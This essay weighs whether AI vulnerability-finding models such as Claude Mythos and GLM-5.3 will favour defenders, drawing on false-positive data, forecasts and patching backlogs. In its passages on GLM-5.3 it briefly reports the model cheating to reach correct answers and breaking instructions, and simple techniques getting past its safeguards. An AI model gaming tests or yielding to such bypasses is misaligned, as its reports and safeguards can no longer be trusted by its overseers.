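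Repeated attempts by a model to find vulnerabilities can be far from independent. In older tests described in Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities in 5 per cent of open-source projects with one attempt at each, and in just over 33 per cent with 30 attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 30 attempts would have found vulnerabilities in about 79 per cent of projects. Blind spots may not explain all of the shortfall, because some projects may have contained nothing for the model to find, but repeated attempts help only with flaws that the model can sometimes find.

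A bug from spring 2026 is a more direct example. Anthropic had changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. By mistake, the tool kept deleting it at every later step, which made Claude forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed multiple human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later reran its review tool with access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

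This is only one bug, and not a security flaw, but it shows that human and AI reviewers can all miss the same mistake. The remedies were a better model and more context, not more reviewers of the same kind. Static analysis tools probably overlap less with a Claude agent's mistakes than a second Claude agent would, because they work in a completely different way. Anthropic could measure the overlap between two agents by planting 100 bugs. If each agent caught 30 and their mistakes were independent, both would catch about nine of the same bugs. If they had 25 in common, the second agent would have added very little.

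### Comparisons and costs

Few companies can judge these tools from their makers' figures, and competitors' figures aren't independent either. Qodo, which sells its own code reviewer, found that its product beat Claude's by 12 points in F1 score on a benchmark that Qodo had designed. F1 combines the share of real bugs a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. It is a better measure than the number of comments, because a tool can't raise its score just by commenting more.

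Anthropic said in March that its multi-agent review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25 per pull request. At that price, a company with 1,000 pull requests a week would pay roughly $800,000 to $1.3 million a year. Clinton accepts that Anthropic's total costs will grow with the amount of code, but he expects the cost per scan to fall. He advises security teams to plan for what they would run if scanning were nearly free.

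### Finding flaws in open-source software

Clinton cites Anthropic's search of open-source software as evidence that models can find subtle vulnerabilities. On February 5, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in it. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who ran the search, put Claude on a virtual machine with the latest versions of the projects and ordinary tools such as debuggers, but gave it no special instructions for using the tools.

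Some of these projects had been through years of fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to the software to try to make it crash. Claude often worked more like a human researcher. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, fuzzing and a first reading of the code revealed nothing important. Claude then read the history of changes to the code, found an earlier security fix, and searched for places where the programmers had not applied it. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, Claude noticed that the code assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original. It worked out how the compression method could break that assumption and produced a file that proved the flaw existed.

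The team concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, because crashes and standard tools make such flaws fairly easy to confirm. Claude removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff or an outside researcher had validated every flaw. A month later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described 22 more vulnerabilities that Claude had found in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity.

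These results show that Claude can find serious flaws that earlier testing had missed. Clinton also cites the 500 flaws to explain why AI should be good at finding mistakes between services in staging. They are weaker evidence for that, because the team had mostly searched the source code of separate projects for memory corruption. A service that shows one customer another's invoices doesn't crash, so confirming that kind of flaw requires knowing what the software is supposed to do.

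### Khlaaf's objection

Anthropic made larger claims in April about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the company had given neither false-positive rates nor a comparison with existing automated tools. She added that outside experts could not check the claims while Anthropic withheld the model. The February announcement also left out a relevant figure: it gave the number of validated flaws but not the number of reports that the validators had rejected.

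Anthropic has since published data on false positives. In May, it reported that people, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. By November 2, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Claude models and confirmed 94.2 per cent, so about one in 17 was a false positive.

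This largely answers the worry that Claude produces mostly noise. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2 per cent includes duplicates and real bugs that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms work for Anthropic and had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, giving priority to the serious ones, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. None of these numbers measures how many flaws Claude missed.

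Her request for a comparison with other tools is harder to satisfy. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer program curl, offers a little evidence. His project had already used several AI scanners, along with static analysis and years of fuzzing, before someone with access to Mythos scanned the code for him. Mythos still found a vulnerability, which suggests it can add something to the older tools. But a tool that runs last can find only the flaws the others missed, so the curl scan can't show which tool is best. To find out, someone would have to run them all on the same version of the code, with similar budgets, and count the false alarms as well as the flaws.

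## Will defenders come out ahead?

On April 29, 2025, Clinton appeared on the RSA Conference panel with Matt Knight of OpenAI and Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence. According to Conference Intel, the speakers agreed that defenders were ahead of attackers but could soon lose their lead. By June 2026, Clinton expected defenders to gain a permanent advantage, but only after a dangerous transition.

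Between the two talks, Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities and turn them into working exploits without expert help. The company did not release it to the public. On April 7, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that selected organisations would get access, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

### The forecast and its dates

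In *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure*, the slides for his June 24 keynote, Clinton (2026) advised defenders on the "next 7-10 months", the time he estimated was left before an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matched Mythos. In the abstract, he wrote that software would stop shipping with security bugs in two to five years. By then, he expected every company to run a Mythos-class model in the automated pipeline that builds, tests and releases its code.

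According to a second-hand summary, the forecast also includes about 18 very hard months after the open-weight models arrive. That period does not appear in the slides or the abstract, so this part of the forecast is less certain than the others.

| Part of the forecast | Time given | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches Mythos | 7 to 10 months | Late January to late April 2027 |
| The very hard period ends | About 18 months later | Late July to late October 2028 |
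| Software stops shipping with security bugs | 2 to 5 years | June 2028 to June 2031 |

On these dates, the hard period could end almost three years before defenders gain the advantage. Perhaps Clinton thinks the worst will be over once the largest vendors have scanned their products, while the rest of the industry takes longer. But he gives no reason why attacks should ease before the software improves.

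Accounts of the keynote also differ on what the 7 to 10 months meant. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) describes the figure as Clinton's "explicitly personal estimate" of the time left. Converge Digest also reported it as a forecast, but reported it as Anthropic's estimate of how far open-weight models already trailed the best closed ones as well. A lag of that length, counted from the announcement of Mythos, would end between November 2026 and February 2027. The slides support reading the figure as a forecast. The estimate was too long on either reading.

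### How quickly the ability spread

Clinton argues that every major model will learn to hack because hacking skill comes with coding skill. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos to program better and had not set out to build a hacking tool. This is plausible, because a good programmer and a good attacker both have to work out what code will do in cases its author never considered. If he is right, labs that publish their models' weights will eventually publish a model that can hack well.

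The Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate the two skills. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. Moonshot published the weights in November. The test result is good evidence for Clinton's premise, since most of the ability remained after a deliberate attempt to reduce it.

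Another Chinese company, Z.ai, did the opposite. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities during training. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, where models look for known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop exploits. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with the model before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By then, Glasswing's first partners had been able to use Mythos for nearly five months.

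Anthropic acknowledged on September 29 that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in attackers' hands (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open-weight models are dangerous. However, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. That rating doesn't make it equal to Mythos, though *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described it as close. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the testing company Irregular saw it complete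 some multistage attacks but break instructions in separate tests. Cheating can make a model's benchmark score overstate its hacking ability.

If GLM-5.3 is close enough to count, it arrived five to eight months earlier than Clinton forecast. His colleague Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was further off. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported in April that Clark expected Chinese open models with these abilities within a year and a half. Alex Stamos, then at the security company Corridor, came closest, giving defenders "something like six months" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

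The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a similar lag in July. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a Claude model from February on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on other tests. If that lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models will match the best closed models of November 2026 between March and June 2027.

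The early arrival also affects the rest of the forecast. If the 18 hard months began when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, they will end around February 2028, about four months before the earliest date for the defenders' advantage. Clinton could move his forecast of that advantage earlier, but only if vendors are also moving faster than he expected.

### Scanning code before attackers see it

Clinton's strongest point is that vendors can look for flaws before attackers do. An attacker usually sees a program only after its release, while the vendor can search it at every stage of development, as Anthropic does with its own code. Scanning also gets cheaper as models improve. Clinton adds in his slides that there are "only so many ways for software to be wrong" that are useful to an attacker. If that number is small enough, a vendor can eventually remove nearly all such flaws, and an attacker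 with an equally good model will find few.

If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the vendor's AI scan finds 95 of them, an attacker with the same model and a similar budget will struggle to find the other five, because the model has already missed them once. Shared blind spots protect the vendor here, although they are a weakness in a group of AI reviewers.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who makes many more attempts or uses a newer model. A vendor that scanned a product in 2027 would have to scan it again with the better models of 2028 and get customers to install the fixes. Vendors also keep adding code, which introduces new flaws. The advantage Clinton describes for defenders is therefore permanent only if vendors keep scanning and their models stay about as good as the attackers'.

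Defenders also need access to those models. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic opened Glasswing to another 150 organisations in June, and in October Anthropic moved existing members into a wider programme with three levels of access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. For Clinton's forecast to come true, they would need access within two to five years.

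### Finding is faster than fixing

Glasswing has shown that models can find flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic's public ledger for open-source software listed nearly 38,000 candidate flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the same two months. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the projects' maintainers. That would mean that maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about.

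The true share is higher. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they had answered Anthropic's report. That is 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws reported. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products.

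The partners' results look better for Clinton. Anthropic says a release by Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on Anthropic's repairs to its own systems but gave no figure for the issues still open. But even a company with plenty of staff has to change how it works. After a month of scanning its code with Mythos, Rubrik had so many possible flaws to check that it rebuilt its review process, according to SiliconANGLE's *A month with Anthropic's Mythos left Rubrik rethinking remediation* (2026).

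Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, cannot do that so easily. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies people's capacity to check findings as the main limit. Projects that join the new service receive findings directly, which moves much of the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. The confirmed reports were 24 per cent of those assessed, far below the 94.2 per cent that outside firms had confirmed in Anthropic's wider search. But curl is a single project, and years of testing had already removed most of its easier bugs.

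Unfixed flaws also become more dangerous with time, because someone else may find them. The ledger listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck attributed to other people finding and fixing the same bugs. If other defenders can find these bugs, attackers can too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites growing rediscovery as a reason to give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before the company publishes a serious flaw. The shorter deadline, which applies to reports from January 2027, may speed up repairs, but if a maintainer misses it, attackers can read about a flaw that is still unfixed.

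In October 2026 Anthropic admitted that Glasswing had not reduced the risk enough. That month it launched a Cyber Mission, which its *Security* page describes as a long-term commitment. The admission counts against a quick end to the hard period, because Glasswing was meant to use the months before attackers caught up. It is weaker evidence against the later part of the forecast, which concerns new software, because a vendor that finds a flaw before release doesn't need millions of customers to install a patch.

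### Systems that stay unpatched

Two months before Clinton's keynote, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan rejected the idea of a permanent asymmetry between attack and defence in Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. They argued that the outcome depends on how easily people can find, verify and patch a flaw. Flaws in a web application on a standard cloud service may be hard to find, but the owner can patch them quickly once someone does. Industrial equipment and household devices often have flaws that are easy to find and hard or impossible to patch. In large distributed systems, it can be difficult to tell whether a suspected flaw is real.

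Schneier and Raghavan disagree with Clinton less than this suggests. They expect that defence will "eventually, probably" benefit more than offence, especially in phones, browsers and major internet services, after what may be a few years of constant hacks. Clinton's slides concede that critical infrastructure and operational technology, the systems that run machinery, will take longer. But he expects these systems to catch up, while Schneier and Raghavan doubt that some of them can be patched at all. Even if every vendor stopped shipping flaws in 2031, an unpatchable controller installed in 2027 and kept for 20 years would still be running its old code in 2047.

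Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about technology and defence, is more worried about the owners of such systems. In *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), he argues that early access helps the largest companies but not the county water utility, the regional hospital or the school district. These organisations run software that nobody has time to patch, and he expects them to stay exposed for years. Clinton's argument only partly addresses this concern. Hosted software can help small organisations, since the vendor patches it for everyone at once, but a hospital can't move its scanners and pumps to the cloud.

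Blank also assumes that attackers' abilities double every four months, so a response that is fast enough today would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. He doesn't show that harm grows at the same rate, and a water utility that disconnects its pumps from the internet is safer however capable attackers' AI models are. His main point is still hard to dispute, since Anthropic's new disclosure policy makes an exception for critical infrastructure because its operators often can't install a fix within 30 or 45 days.

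### Does the advantage depend on secrecy?

The forecast depends on keeping model weights secure. If the weights of a Mythos-class model leak, Clinton wrote, "the advantage inverts overnight". He also warned that defenders will turn to open-weight models if they can't rely on access to closed ones. He wants laboratories to protect the weights while giving as many defenders as possible access to the model. He recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a program is using it, so that a laboratory can run its model in other companies' data centres with less risk of theft.

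Two days later, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the dispute about restricting Mythos no longer mattered because open-weight models had advanced. GLM-5.3 soon supported that view by giving attackers a model of roughly the same class as Mythos without anyone stealing Anthropic's weights.

Clinton's forecast already implied this. If an open-weight equivalent arrives within ten months, as he expected, keeping Mythos secret can delay attackers by ten months at most. Secrecy can still help if laboratories use it to give defenders a few months with each new model before attackers get an equivalent, but that lead is temporary and has to be renewed with every model.

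The condition also fits badly with the argument about scanning. Once vendors have removed the flaws that a Mythos-class model can find, someone who steals that model should find little to exploit in their new products. A leak would do most damage during the transition, while products with the old flaws are still in use. So either the advantage will eventually be able to survive a leak, or Clinton shouldn't call it permanent. The first is more consistent with the rest of what he says.

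### Getting through the transition

So far attackers have exploited only a small share of recorded flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws for the year by mid-November, of which about 1.4 per cent were exploited, a similar share to before. This counts against the idea that every flaw an AI finds will lead to an attack. But because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. The figure also came too early to show much about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for less than three months.

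VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. At the general rate of exploitation, attackers would have used about six. The lower number might also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Neither count includes flaws that only attackers know about.

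A test from December 2026 is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Clinton had imagined in Las Vegas that an amateur might reproduce a major attack for a hundred dollars, and this result is much closer to that than anything he could cite then. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

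The test shows that hardening a network may not be enough, but it doesn't show whether a team that investigates alerts would have stopped the intruder. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, attackers could have this ability by mid-2027, well within the hard period. Clinton's countdown to one Mythos-class model doesn't account for the possibility that attacks will get harder to stop after it ends.

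His advice still makes sense under these conditions. Zero-trust networks limit how far an intruder can go after getting in through an unpatched flaw. AI-assisted operations can help defenders notice an intrusion sooner, as CLUE is meant to do at Anthropic. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Faster patching matters more now that models can turn a published flaw into an exploit.

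Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting equipment that can't be patched behind a restrictive, regularly updated firewall. This is probably the most useful part of their advice for the organisations Blank worries about. It needs no language model, and a small water utility could do it now, long before its suppliers stop shipping buggy products.
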